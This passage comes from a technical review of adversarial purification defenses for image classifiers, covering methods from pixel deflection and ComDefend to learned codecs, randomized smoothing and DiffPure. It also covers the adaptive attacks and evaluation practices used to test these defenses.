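3. If v is smaller than this number, replace the pixel with a randomly chosen neighbor from a small window around it.

Once picked, a background pixel with v = 0.1 has a 90% chance of being replaced, while a pixel on the object with v = 0.9 has a 10% chance. The last step is wavelet denoising with the BayesShrink rule, which Mustafa and colleagues later combined with super-resolution.

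The table gives ResNet-50's accuracy in percent on ImageNet pictures that it labeled correctly before the attack. The attacks did not take the defense into account, and the complete method took a majority vote over ten runs.

| Cleaning step | No attack | FGSM | I-FGSM | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 26.3 | 4.8 |
| Wavelet denoising only | 98.7 | 40.6 | 31.2 | 61.1 | 95.4 |
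| Pixel deflection only | 97.4 | 79.7 | 82.4 | 86.3 | 95.4 |
| Both | 98.9 | 81.5 | 83.7 | 90.3 | 98.0 |

The activation map contributed little to these results. Without wavelet denoising, deflecting pixels anywhere in the image recovered 73.5% of FGSM images and 88.0% of I-FGSM images. Using the map raised these figures to 74.6% and 91.2%, and slightly lowered the figure for DeepFool. Replacing about one pixel in a thousand was enough to undo most of the attacks, so the results are stronger evidence that the attacks were fragile than that finding the object helps.

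An informed attacker could also concentrate the perturbation on the object, where the purifier changes the image least. Prakash and colleagues raise this objection against an earlier method that crops the image around the object, and argue that their own random choices can still reach any region. Athalye and Carlini broke the defense with BPDA, without exploiting the map. Their targeted attack succeeded on 97% of images, where success meant that the classifier gave the chosen label in at least nine of ten runs.

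Tran, Patrick and colleagues (2020), in *SAD*, applied the same idea to JPEG. Like SHIELD, SAD varies the quality from block to block, but according to saliency instead of at random. A separate network predicts which parts of the picture people would regard as the main object. If S is a block's average saliency on a scale from 0 to 255, and Q is a list of n qualities in rising order, the block's quality is the entry in Q at position

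⌊S · n / 255⌋

counting from zero, where the brackets mean rounding down. With the list 20, 50, 70, 70, 80, 90, a background block with S = 20 gets quality 20 and an object block with S = 230 gets quality 90. The object therefore keeps most of its detail, along with most of any perturbation on it.

Tran and colleagues attacked a VGG-16 classifier with FGSM, cleaned the images, and measured how well other networks could still find the main object. On 1,000 pictures of complex scenes, one such network's saliency maps had a correlation of 0.912 with human labels before the attack and 0.843 after it. SAD raised the correlation to 0.851 with the list above and to 0.862 with the gentler list 50, 70, 90. Uniform JPEG compression at quality 80 gave 0.840, and SHIELD gave 0.830. Tran and colleagues didn't test whether SAD restores correct labels, and left this to future work.

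With a different saliency network, the stronger list lowered the correlation from 0.825 to 0.817, while the gentler one raised it to 0.831. The gentler list did better with both networks, so the scores may mainly measure how well the picture is preserved rather than how well an attack is removed. SAD would also be a poor choice against an adversarial patch, because the saliency network is likely to mark a conspicuous patch as important, and SAD will then preserve it at the highest quality.

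## Compression and reconstruction networks, 2019 onward

A compression network learns from examples which parts of a picture to keep. One half turns the picture into a short code, and the other half rebuilds the picture from it. Designers who use such a network as a purifier hope the picture's content will fill the code and leave no room for the perturbation.

### ComDefend

*ComDefend* (Jia, Wei and colleagues, 2018) purifies images with two networks, each with nine convolutional layers of 3 by 3 filters. The first network, the compressor, takes the three color values of each pixel, expands them to as many as 256 numbers, and then reduces these to 12. The image keeps its width and height, so every pixel has its own 12 numbers, which depend on the 19 by 19 pixels around it. ComDefend rounds each number to 0 or 1, so each pixel takes up 12 bits instead of 24. The second network turns the 12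 bits back into three color values.

The researchers trained both networks together, by minimizing

L = (1/2N) · Σ ‖Rec(Com(x) + φ) − x‖² + λ · ‖Com(x)‖²

Com is the compressor, Rec is the reconstructor, φ is random noise and N is the number of training pictures. The first term measures how far the rebuilt picture is from the original. The second is meant to make the code use more zeros, but it had little effect on accuracy. In a test on 1,000 pictures, a classifier's accuracy was 91.82% with the chosen λ of 0.0001 and 91.45% with λ set to zero.

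Adding noise during training makes the code binary. A sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), maps each of the compressor's outputs u to a value between 0 and 1. Without noise, the compressor learns to store detail in intermediate values, and rounding them to 0 or 1 destroys the picture. Jia and colleagues therefore added noise with a variance of 20 (a typical size of about 4.5) before the sigmoid. An output of 1 would normally become 0.73, but typical noise can turn it into anything from 0.03 to 0.996. An output of 20 almost always stays above 0.99. Only large positive and negative outputs carry information reliably, and the sigmoid turns these into values near 1 and 0.

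Jia and colleagues chose a code length of 12 bits because it gave the most accurate reconstructions, not because of any effect on attacks. The differences in accuracy between code lengths were small and irregular. Sixteen bits gave a slightly worse reconstruction than eight, probably by an accident of training, since a longer code can hold everything that a shorter one can.

ComDefend was trained on 50,000 clean CIFAR-10 images. Jia and colleagues regarded the use of only clean images as their main advantage over the guided denoiser, which needs a large set of adversarial images. ComDefend processes larger images in patches, and took 1.2 seconds per ImageNet image versus 2.7 for the denoiser.

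The table gives a ResNet-50's accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. In the last row, the classifier was also retrained on ComDefend's output.

| Cleaning step | No attack | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 20 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bit-depth reduction and smoothing | 84 | 20 | 0 | 75 | 78 |
| PixelDefend | 85 | 46 | 46 | 80 | 78 |
| ComDefend | 91 | 84 | 41 | 88 | 87 |
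| ComDefend, retrained classifier | 92 | 89 | 47 | 90 | 90 |

BIM was the hardest attack for ComDefend, as it had been for several earlier purifiers. ComDefend's accuracy fell from 78% at 2/255 to 34% at 16/255 under BIM but hardly changed under the other attacks.

The weakness was more serious on ImageNet, where a ResNet-101 under BIM with a budget of 8/255 had an accuracy of 12% with ComDefend and 36% with the guided denoiser. ComDefend did better on unaltered images (67% compared with 54%) and slightly better under the other three attacks. But the denoiser may have been a poor match for this classifier, because Liao and colleagues had measured almost no loss of clean accuracy in their own tests. In a further ImageNet comparison, Jia and colleagues reduced the budgets for the iterative attack to 3/255 and 5/255, arguing that no defense is necessary at 8/255 and above because people can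 see the noise.

The ComDefend paper describes no attack through the compressor, but *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) calls its attacks white-box and criticizes the lack of black-box tests. An informed attacker would have little difficulty adapting, because everything in ComDefend except the rounding has an ordinary gradient, and the output is close enough to the input that BPDA with the identity function is a natural choice. Ding and colleagues ran that attack on CIFAR-10 with budgets from 2/255 to 8/255, and ComDefend did worse than their own method. They explain that ComDefend was not designed with BPDA in mind.

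### How much the code can hold

ComDefend's code for a CIFAR-10 picture has room for an FGSM perturbation, so the bottleneck alone can't exclude it. The picture has 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels, and its code has 12,288 bits, or 12 per pixel. FGSM moves each of the picture's 3,072 color values up or down by the same amount, so recording the directions takes one bit per value, a quarter of the code. The other 9,216 bits leave three per color value for the picture, as many as three-bit rounding keeps.

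The networks might still remove an adversarial pattern, since they learned to encode clean pictures and may not represent the pattern well. But this depends on what they learned, and the length of the code doesn't guarantee it.

Jia and colleagues also argue that compression leaves an attacker fewer pictures to search. They put the number of possible pictures at 32 × 32 × 2²⁴ before compression and 32 × 32 × 2¹² after it. These figures add the options for each pixel instead of multiplying them. The correct numbers are 2²⁴⁵⁷⁶ and 2¹²²⁸⁸, so even after compression an attacker still has an enormous number of pictures to search.

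Learned codecs can compress photographs into short codes. *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* tested two of them, ELIC and HiFiC, at about 0.14 and 0.15 bits per pixel. At 0.14 bits per pixel, the code for a 224 by 224 pixel photograph is about 7,000 bits long. Recording whether a perturbation raised or lowered each color value would take 150,528 bits, so the code is too short to record an arbitrary perturbation.

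The table gives accuracy in percent under ten steps of I-FGSM at 8/255. The images came from Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet with ten easily distinguished classes.

| Codec | ResNet-50, attack ignores codec | ResNet-50, attack includes codec | Vision Transformer, attack ignores codec | Vision Transformer, attack includes codec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | – | 0.6 | – |
| JPEG, quality 25 | 98.5 | 21.0 | 56.5 | 4.1 |
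| ELIC | 98.1 | 29.3 | 96.8 | 19.6 |
| HiFiC | 96.2 | 20.1 | 98.4 | 8.0 |

ELIC and HiFiC removed nearly all of the attack's effect when it ignored the codec, but most of this protection disappeared when the attack included the codec, even though it ran for only ten steps. A short code rules out most perturbations, but an attacker needs only one that works. The perturbation can work without being stored in the code if it changes the code into one for another picture that the classifier gets wrong, and 7,000 bits can describe a vast number of pictures.

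### Rounding followed by super-resolution

In *Adversarial example defense based on image reconstruction*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021) tried to improve on ComDefend's results under BIM. They reduced each image's bit depth, then repaired the damage with a network modeled on EDSR, the super-resolution network that Mustafa and colleagues had used. They trained their network on FGSM images, with the clean originals as the target.

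On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grayscale pictures of clothing, accuracy under BIM was 87% at 8/255 and 86% at 25/255, compared with 70% and 60% for ComDefend. Accuracy on unaltered pictures was lower, at 89% compared with 93%.

The CIFAR-10 results are less consistent. At a budget of 0.005, or about 1.3/255, BIM reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy from 84% to 23%, and the purifier raised it to 59%. The paper also reports that the purifier raised accuracy under BIM from 2% to 70%, apparently at a budget of 0.01, which should be harder to defend against. Zhang and colleagues describe no attack through the purifier, and BPDA can handle its rounding step.

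### Repeated compression

Several rounds of compression might remove more of a perturbation than one. Ferrari, Becattini and colleagues (2023), in *(Compress and Restore)*, applied JPEG compression, restored the image with a generative network, and repeated the cycle. They trained a separate restoration network for each compression level and switched networks from one cycle to the next, which makes the gradient hard to approximate.

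Their tests included BPDA, and the switching was essential for significant robustness. That is a reason for caution, because a defense that relies on gradients being hard to approximate may fail once an attacker finds a better approximation.

*Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* reported an even simpler version without restoration. After five rounds of JPEG, accuracy on Imagenette was above 90% at a perturbation size of 8/255, even though the attack computed its gradients through all five rounds. Clean accuracy hardly fell even after 50 rounds. Seven rounds of ELIC or HiFiC gave only about 40% accuracy, and HiFiC badly damaged clean images.

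Later the same year, Räber and colleagues showed that this result came mainly from gradient masking. They attacked repeated JPEG with gradients computed through fewer rounds than the defense used. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet under PGD at 8/255.

| JPEG rounds in the defense | JPEG rounds in the attack | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 67.92 |
| 50 | 10 | 58.76 |
| 50 | 5 | 43.56 |
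| 50 | 1 | 7.10 |
| 1 | 1 | 5.50 |
| 0 | 25 | 78.94 |

Fifty rounds were hardly better than one against an attack that used a single round. The last row gives the clearest evidence of masking, because an attack computed through 25 rounds barely affected a classifier with no defense, whose clean accuracy was 80.64%.

The longer attacks may have failed because of the smooth version of JPEG that Räber and colleagues used. This version, from Shin and Song, has a slope close to zero near whole numbers of rounding steps. In the earlier example, a wave pattern whose strength was 0.375 steps from a whole number had a slope of 0.42. After one round, the strength is only 0.375³, or about 0.05, steps away, so the slope in the second round is about 0.008. The two rounds together pass on less than 0.4% of the gradient. Rounds after the first hardly change the picture, but they shrink the gradient so much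 that it becomes useless.

### Distortion and realism

Räber and colleagues then asked why some learned codecs are harder to attack than others. Their answer is realism, which they distinguish from distortion. Distortion is the average distance between a picture and its reconstruction:

D = E[Δ(x, x̂)]

Here x is the original, x̂ is the reconstruction, and Δ is a measure such as squared pixel error. Realism compares whole collections of pictures:

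R = −d(p_x̂, p_x)

where p_x is the distribution of natural pictures, p_x̂ is the distribution of reconstructions, and d measures how much the two differ. R is zero when reconstructions as a group can't be told apart from natural pictures, and negative otherwise.

A codec that replaces a lawn with smooth green has low distortion, because the average color is close to every blade of grass. It has poor realism, because real lawns have texture. Another codec might draw new blades of grass in different places, which raises the distortion but looks more natural. Designers balance these aims by minimizing

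L = L_rate + λD − βR

where L_rate is the expected length of the code, and λ and β set the importance of distortion and realism.

Räber and colleagues propose that realism could help by avoiding compression artifacts, which look unfamiliar to the classifier and can cause mistakes, and by adding plausible new detail that may hide the perturbation. The distortion must be large enough to remove the perturbation but small enough to preserve the content.

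The tested codecs differ in how they were trained. Hyperprior and ELIC are trained for low distortion. HiFiC adds a second network trained to distinguish reconstructions from real photographs, which pushes the codec toward realism. MRIC and CRDR have an adjustable β, so the same codec can produce pictures with low or high realism.

All five attacks used PGD, but with different sources of gradients or different goals. The first left out the codec, and the second passed gradients through it. Two others used BPDA, one with the identity function and the other with a U-Net trained to imitate the codec. The fifth was designed to maximize the codec's distortion of the image, regardless of the label. The table gives a ResNet-50's accuracy in percent on ImageNet at 4/255. The U-Net attacks ran for 100 steps, the distortion attacks for 20, and the rest for ten.

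| Codec | No attack | Ignores codec | Codec's gradients | Identity | U-Net | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.7 | 48.8 | 78.8 | 10.9 | 1.0 | 78.8 |
| HiFiC | 61.5 | 59.5 | 11.8 | 44.7 | 24.0 | 59.2 |
| ELIC | 60.0 | 58.8 | 16.4 | 40.0 | 18.0 | 54.5 |
| JPEG | 70.3 | 65.7 | 8.7 | 18.7 | 5.2 | 68.7 |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.0 | 44.9 | 16.3 | 39.4 | 29.0 | 41.3 |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.7 | 59.8 | 35.9 | 56.4 | 47.6 | 55.7 |
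| MRIC, low realism | 52.8 | 51.0 | 26.7 | – | – | – |
| MRIC, high realism | 63.1 | 59.3 | 39.0 | – | – | – |

Hyperprior is the earlier example of gradient masking, with about 79% accuracy when attacked using its own gradients and 1% when attacked using the U-Net's. Räber and colleagues confirmed the masking by replacing Hyperprior's gradients with random numbers. After 400 steps, accuracy was 79.22% with the random numbers and 78.92% with the real gradients, so the two were about equally useful to an attacker.

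Attacks that try to distort the output had much less effect on classification, but they matter to anyone who relies on the codec for storage. *Fast Test-Time Refinement for Robust Learned Image Compression* (2026) considers attacks on a codec's file size and picture quality as well as on later tasks. An earlier defense for such codecs was tested only against attackers who did not account for it, so the paper adds fully informed attackers, one of whom uses BPDA.

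### Does realism itself make a codec robust?

The best evidence that realism improves robustness comes from CRDR and MRIC, because each codec can be compared at high and low realism. After 400 steps of PGD at 4/255, CRDR kept 19.22% accuracy with high realism and 7.68% with low realism. Robust accuracy rose steadily as Räber and colleagues increased β.

Measurements of the classifier's loss around attacked images also suggest that gradient masking doesn't explain the difference. The loss had a standard deviation of 0.334 with low realism and 0.316 with high realism, so the high-realism surface was no rougher, although both were much rougher than the 0.054 for the classifier alone. CRDR's own gradients were also far more useful to an attacker than Hyperprior's. With 100 steps each, an attack through high-realism CRDR reduced accuracy to 20.84%, while the U-Net attack reduced it to 47.62%.

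Räber and colleagues acknowledge that CRDR still has some gradient masking that standard PGD doesn't fully overcome. At 8/255, high-realism CRDR had 24.32% accuracy when the attack computed gradients at the defense's own setting of β, but 21.18% when it computed them at a much lower setting. For the low-realism version, its own setting gave the strongest attack. High realism therefore seems to make the gradients slightly less useful to an attacker.

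The number of attack steps has a much larger effect. High-realism CRDR still had 36.10% accuracy after ten steps, but this had fallen to 19.94% after 200. Most of the drop came early, so running this attack for longer than 400 steps would probably not lower accuracy much, though a better attack might.

Part of the gap between the two settings comes from a difference in clean accuracy. In the same test, the classifier labeled 62.02% of unaltered images correctly with high realism but only 46.14% with low realism. Under attack, CRDR kept 31% of its clean accuracy with high realism and 17% with low realism, a smaller advantage for high realism than the unadjusted accuracies under attack show.

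Even this comparison may favor realism, because Räber and colleagues used standard classifiers pretrained on ordinary photographs. Low-realism pictures differ more from the training images, so those classified correctly may be closer to the decision boundary. Retraining the classifier on each codec's output would help separate the effect of realism from that of familiarity, and Guo and colleagues found that such retraining greatly improved their purifiers.

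Comparisons between different codecs support the claim less. HiFiC was trained for realism and ELIC was not, yet their clean accuracies are similar. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, the strongest attack on each reduced accuracy to 11.83% with HiFiC and 16.43% with ELIC. At 8/255, HiFiC did better, with 6.65% compared with 4.98% for ELIC. MRIC with low realism did better than HiFiC at both budgets. A codec's design seems to matter at least as much as its realism.

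Räber and colleagues also treat Hyperprior and HiFiC as low- and high-realism versions of one design. But Hyperprior's clean accuracy of 78.73% suggests that it hardly changed the images, while HiFiC lost much of their detail. HiFiC's better result under attack could be due to stronger compression.

In another test, placing high-realism CRDR in front of 11 leading robust classifiers from RobustBench, a public ranking of defended models, lowered accuracy for all 11, with and without an attack. At an attack budget of 4/255, one classifier fell from 65.12% to 60.18% and another from 70.66% to 66.76%. Losses at this budget ranged from 3.9 to 6.0 percentage points, exceeding the losses of 1.4 to 2.7 points on unaltered pictures. Räber and colleagues suggest that compression discards features that robust classifiers rely on, or that these classifiers are too closely fitted to ImageNet pictures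 and to the noise that PGD produces.

This counts against the idea that a realistic reconstruction removes the perturbation whatever classifier follows, because a purifier that did so should at least not make a robust classifier less accurate under attack. Without a codec, the robust classifiers kept 58% to 71% accuracy at a perturbation size of 4/255, far above any of the codecs with an ordinary classifier.

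The results support the narrower conclusion that more realism makes CRDR and MRIC harder to attack with the methods tried so far. Räber and colleagues excluded codecs based on diffusion models, which produce the most realistic pictures, because attacking them takes too much computation. They also didn't repeat the experiments with different random seeds.

### Attacks after compression

When a purifier compresses an attacked image x + δ, the classifier receives C(x + δ), where C is the compression step. Evans and colleagues studied the reverse order, in which the attacker changes the compressed image and the classifier receives C(x) + η, with a limit on the size of η. This attacker needs no gradients through JPEG because compression happens before the attack.

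To test their explanation that compression shrinks the classifier's margin, they sampled a 61 by 61 grid of nearby pictures around each of 100 correctly classified ones. One axis of the grid followed the loss gradient and the other followed a random direction. As JPEG quality fell from 95 to 10, the classifier labeled fewer of these neighbors correctly, and the average margin fell. However, they perturbed the pictures before compressing them, which is the order a purifier uses.

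Their mathematical argument is unsound. They assume that changing the picture by δ changes the scores by at most K·‖δ‖, for some constant K, and conclude that the distance to the nearest adversarial image is at most the margin divided by K. But the assumption implies that this distance is *at least* about that large, so it can't show that an attack will succeed nearby. JPEG's rounding also causes sudden jumps, which violate the assumption wherever they occur.

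The experiments give some support to the claim, but the effect is probably smaller than it first appears. The gap between 23.4% and 8.5% accuracy on CIFAR-100, mentioned earlier, seems to come from different perturbation budgets. Another table in the paper compares the two orders at equal budgets, with accuracy in percent:

| Budget | FGSM | JPEG, then FGSM | PGD | JPEG, then PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
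| 0.02 | 42.10 | 38.20 | 28.50 | 22.10 |
| 0.04 | 22.80 | 19.50 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0.06 | 10.03 | 8.46 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.08 | 4.50 | 3.80 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Compression lowered accuracy under FGSM by 0.7 to 3.9 percentage points. Evans and colleagues write that the gap grows with the budget, but it shrinks in these figures. JPEG may cause some or all of this loss even without an attack.

The ImageNet comparison has a similar problem. A ResNet-50 kept 9.67% accuracy under PGD alone and 0.98% when the images were JPEG-compressed before the attack. The paper describes the budgets as identical, but its default settings list 2/255 and five steps for PGD alone, and about 5/255 and ten steps for PGD after JPEG. If those defaults applied, the second attack would have been stronger regardless of compression.

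Six robust CIFAR-100 classifiers were also 4.5 to 8.2 points less accurate under PGD at 8/255 when JPEG compression was applied before classification. The RobustBench result with CRDR was in the same direction, but again the figures don't separate the effect of the attack from the loss of clean accuracy.

Reversing the order, so that JPEG compression followed the FGSM attack, raised one CIFAR-100 classifier's accuracy from 23.38% to 45.86%. Purifiers usually recover some accuracy when the attacker ignores them. Evans and colleagues' warning doesn't apply if the defender compresses the image immediately before classifying it, because the attacker then can't change the compressed version.

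### The effect of picture size

Many of these purifiers were first tested on 32-by-32-pixel images. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) measured how defenses change with resolution. The researchers shrank the same photographs to widths of 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels and trained separate classifiers at each size, for a total of 192 networks across three datasets, four classifier designs and four types of defense.

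The researchers compared JPEG compression, a denoising network, adversarial training, and no defense. For JPEG compression and the denoising network, they trained the classifier on cleaned pictures. They then ran a form of PGD that stops as soon as the label changes, and recorded the mean squared error needed to fool the classifier on 90% of the pictures it had labeled correctly.

The table gives their results for a ResNet-50 on 30 classes of food, converted to a root-mean-square change in brightness levels out of 255. A larger number means the attack had to change the picture more.

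| Defense | 64 pixels | 128 pixels | 256 pixels | 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| JPEG | 1.10 | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Denoising | 1.12 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Adversarial training | 4.53 | 3.11 | 2.37 | 1.92 |

JPEG and denoising helped only a little, and at 400 pixels the classifier with JPEG was easier to attack than the one without it. At every size, an attack needed changes at least four times as large to fool an adversarially trained classifier as to fool one with either purifier. The paper doesn't state whether the attack took the cleaning step into account. If it didn't, an adaptive attack might need even smaller changes.

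The ranking differed between classifiers. One design used a fixed image encoder from CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions. On the food pictures, denoising protected this design better than adversarial training at every size. In identifying which of ten image generators had produced a picture, the same design with JPEG was the most robust network at 400 pixels. Adversarial training produced the most robust network in the other 11 combinations of dataset and size.

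Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that larger pictures are easier to attack. This is true in that they need a smaller average change per pixel, which determines whether a person notices the perturbation. But the perturbation's total Euclidean length rose from about 0.4 to 0.9 for the undefended ResNet-50, because the largest pictures have 39 times as many color values. The linear model described earlier behaves similarly, since many tiny changes can add up to a large change in the score. Robust accuracy measured on CIFAR-10 is therefore likely to overstate how well a purifier would protect larger photographs at the same budget per pixel.

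JPEG compression also does poorly on images at their original resolution. In tests on images given to AI agents, *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) found that an adaptive attack reduced accuracy with this defense from 40.0% to 8.3%.

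## Adding noise and then denoising, 2020 onward

The codecs that Räber and colleagues tested always turn a given picture into the same reconstruction, so a perturbation that fools the classifier once will fool it every time. Since 2020, researchers have developed purifiers that add random noise to the whole picture and then remove it with a trained denoiser. Quilting and several other early purifiers were also random, but Gaussian noise has the advantage that a formula gives an upper limit on how much a small perturbation can change the average result.

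### A vote over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier into a voting system. It makes many copies of the picture, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, classifies the copies, and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if the top label has a probability of at least p, no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

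R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change which label is most probable. Φ(u) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point u standard deviations above its mean. Φ⁻¹ reverses this, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28.

The proof assumes nothing about the classifier. Every picture has a cloud of possible noisy copies around it, and adding a perturbation δ moves the whole cloud by δ. The proof looks for the arrangement of labels that would lose the most votes in this move. In the worst case, a flat boundary at right angles to δ separates the copies with the top label from the rest. The top label's share then falls from p to

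Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than R.

With σ = 0.5 and p at least 0.9, R is 0.64. A perturbation of length 0.3 would leave the top label with at least 75% of the votes. Like PatchCleanser's proof, this guarantee holds against attackers who know the whole system, and gradient masking can't inflate it.

This radius, 0.64, is small for a photograph. The earlier example changed every value of a 224 by 224 color image by 4/255, which gives a length of about 6.1, more than nine times the radius. An attacker who spread a length of 0.64 evenly over the same image would change each value by less than half a brightness level.

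Taking more votes helps only a little. If 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, p is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, which raises R to about 1.9. Reaching 6.1 with the same votes would require a σ of about 1.6, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and that much noise would hide the picture.

Noise alone doesn't mask such a perturbation. In the linear model from earlier, noise with σ = 0.5 typically changes the score by about 1.9, while a perturbation of 4/255 raises it by about 24.

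### Denoising before the vote

Most classifiers do badly on noisy images, so randomized smoothing normally requires training the classifier on them. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) avoids this by passing the noisy images through a denoiser before they reach an existing classifier. The robustness guarantee still holds because the denoiser and classifier count as one classifier in the proof.

The researchers tried several ways of training the denoiser. One minimizes the squared pixel error, and another, the stability loss, favors outputs that keep the classifier's prediction the same, much like Liao and colleagues' guided denoiser. Certified accuracy came close to Cohen and colleagues' when the defender had full access to the classifier, but fell short when the defender could only query it, as with an online image-recognition service.

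*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) replaced the custom denoiser with an existing diffusion model, which has already learned to remove Gaussian noise of many different strengths. *Beyond Classification* (2025) sets out the procedure for one noisy copy:

1. Add Gaussian noise n with variance σ² = (1 − αₜ)/αₜ, where αₜ is a constant that the diffusion model associates with time step t. It is close to 1 when there is little noise and close to 0 when there is a lot.
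2. Scale the result to the form the model expects: xₜ = √αₜ · (x + n).
3. Let the model estimate the clean picture from xₜ.
4. Classify the estimate.

For σ = 0.5 on the model's own pixel scale, αₜ is 0.8, so the model receives the noisy picture multiplied by about 0.89.

This system needed no new training and certified 71% accuracy on ImageNet against perturbations of Euclidean length up to 0.5, 14 percentage points more than any earlier certified defense. It also improved on earlier certified results for lengths up to 2.

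A diffusion model normally removes noise in many small steps, but one large step works well for cleaning images before classification. *DiffSmooth* (2023) shows that one step approximates the average of the images the full process would generate, and that this average is close to the original image under mild conditions. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) notes that taking many steps is slower and lets errors accumulate.

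In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2025) object that the guarantee still requires thousands of noisy copies of each picture and doesn't cover perturbations that exceed the certified radius but remain invisible, such as those at the usual budget of 4/255.

### DiffPure

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, did without the vote and the guarantee. Their method, DiffPure, purifies each picture once and aims to withstand perturbations far longer than any certified radius. It first mixes the input xₐ, which may be adversarial, with standard Gaussian noise z:

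x(t*) = √α(t*) · xₐ + √(1 − α(t*)) · z

As time t runs from 0 to 1, α falls from 1 to nearly 0. The designer chooses the stopping time t*.

DiffPure then runs the process backwards from t* to 0. A backward step of length h has the form

x ← x + ½ · β · h · (x + 2 · s(x, t)) + √(β · h) · z

where β sets how fast noise enters at time t. The score s(x, t) points in the direction in which the noisy picture becomes more probable, and a neural network estimates it. Each step therefore enlarges the picture's values slightly, moves them toward a more probable picture, and adds a little fresh noise.

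A common setting for ImageNet uses 150 of 1,000 noise steps. With the usual noise schedule, α is then about 0.79, so the mixture is 0.89 times the picture plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.46. Relative to the picture, that noise changes a pixel value by about 66 brightness levels, while a typical perturbation changes it by at most 4.

Nie and colleagues proved that the distribution of noisy adversarial images never moves further from that of noisy clean images as t grows. They conclude that the noise washes out the perturbation. However, the theorem gives no rate, and 66 levels of noise can leave the two kinds of image distinguishable. If a perturbation changes every value by 4/255, the noisy copies of the clean image and those of the adversarial image are centered more than 20 standard deviations apart. In principle, someone who knew the perturbation could tell nearly every copy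 apart. The denoiser therefore has to remove most of the perturbation, by treating it as noise and failing to restore it.

A larger t* lets the denoiser replace more of the perturbation, but also more of the object. A second theorem shows that the distance between the purified picture and the clean original is at most the perturbation's length plus two terms that grow with t*. This limit supports keeping t* small, but it can't show that purification removes any of the perturbation, because it is lowest when t* is zero and the picture is unchanged.

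Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, varied the number of noise steps from 30 to 300 on CIFAR-10. As the number increased, clean accuracy fell throughout, while robust accuracy rose at first.

Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure beat adversarial training under AutoAttack by up to 5.44 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 7.68 points on ImageNet. Its advantage reached 36 points against types of attack not used in the adversarial training.

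### Gradients through many denoising steps

Researchers had mostly tested earlier diffusion-like purifiers against BPDA, because ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate results of every denoising step, so computing exact gradients took too much memory. Nie and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, which solves a second equation to recover the intermediate images while it computes the gradient. Its memory use doesn't grow with the number of steps. The gradient is exact in theory, but numerical errors can make it inaccurate in practice.

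Lee and Kim replaced the adjoint method with a surrogate process that removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so that ordinary backpropagation fits in memory. The attack computes gradients through this shorter process and tests the resulting images on the real purifier. The table gives DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, in percent.

| Attack | Source of gradients | Accuracy |
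|---|---|---|
| BPDA | Identity function | 81.45 |
| PGD with EOT | Adjoint method | 74.38 |
| AutoAttack | Surrogate process | 63.60 |
| PGD with EOT | Surrogate process | 46.84 |

BPDA was the weakest attack. Wang and colleagues explain that diffusion purifiers make large, structured changes even to clean pictures, so the identity function approximates them poorly. AutoAttack, the standard test for adversarially trained classifiers, was also much weaker than PGD averaged over 20 random runs per step. Lee and Kim recommend this PGD attack for this kind of purifier, with full gradients when there is enough memory.

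Their attack did even more damage to GDMP, a diffusion purifier that guides each denoising step toward the input picture. GDMP's accuracy was 75.59% under BPDA but 24.06% under their attack. *NADD* suggests that the guidance brings the output so close to an adversarial input that it restores the perturbation.

Lee and Kim also proposed their own purifier, which runs the diffusion process eight times with a gradual noise schedule. According to *NADD*, it kept 55.82% accuracy under PGD with EOT. Räber and colleagues point out that Lee and Kim tested it only with the attack that had defeated DiffPure and designed no new attack for it.

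### Scoring a random defense

A random purifier can succeed on one run and fail on the next with the same image. Early tests usually purified the finished adversarial image once and recorded the label. If the label is wrong in 10% of runs, a single test has a 90% chance of counting the image as safe, but an attacker who can submit it ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

DiffHammer, an attack published in 2024, introduced a stricter score. Its evaluation purifies the image ten times at every step of the attack and counts the attack as successful if any of the results is misclassified. The limit of ten represents a service, such as a login system, that blocks a user after repeated attempts. Kassis and colleagues argue that many systems, including spam and phishing filters, have no such limit.

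DiffHammer also changed the attack, assuming that only some random paths through the purifier are vulnerable and that gradients from the others mislead the attacker. *DiffAttack* (2023) had earlier added a loss at each intermediate denoising step. DiffAttack was designed to address the vanishing gradients, memory use and randomness that had made general attack tools fail.

Kassis and colleagues kept the stricter scoring but found several faults in the gradients behind the earlier results:

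- Attacks averaged too few random runs, which left the gradients noisy.
- A widely used software library rounds the time steps, so the backward pass could use slightly different steps from the forward pass.
- For purifiers with guidance, such as GDMP, the code ignored the influence of the input on the guidance. It could also draw different random numbers on the backward pass.
- DiffHammer's code in effect used Lee and Kim's surrogate process, but implemented it incorrectly.

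The replacement, DiffGrad, saves only the image at each denoising step and recomputes the rest of that step when the gradient reaches it. This gives exact gradients without storing the whole calculation.

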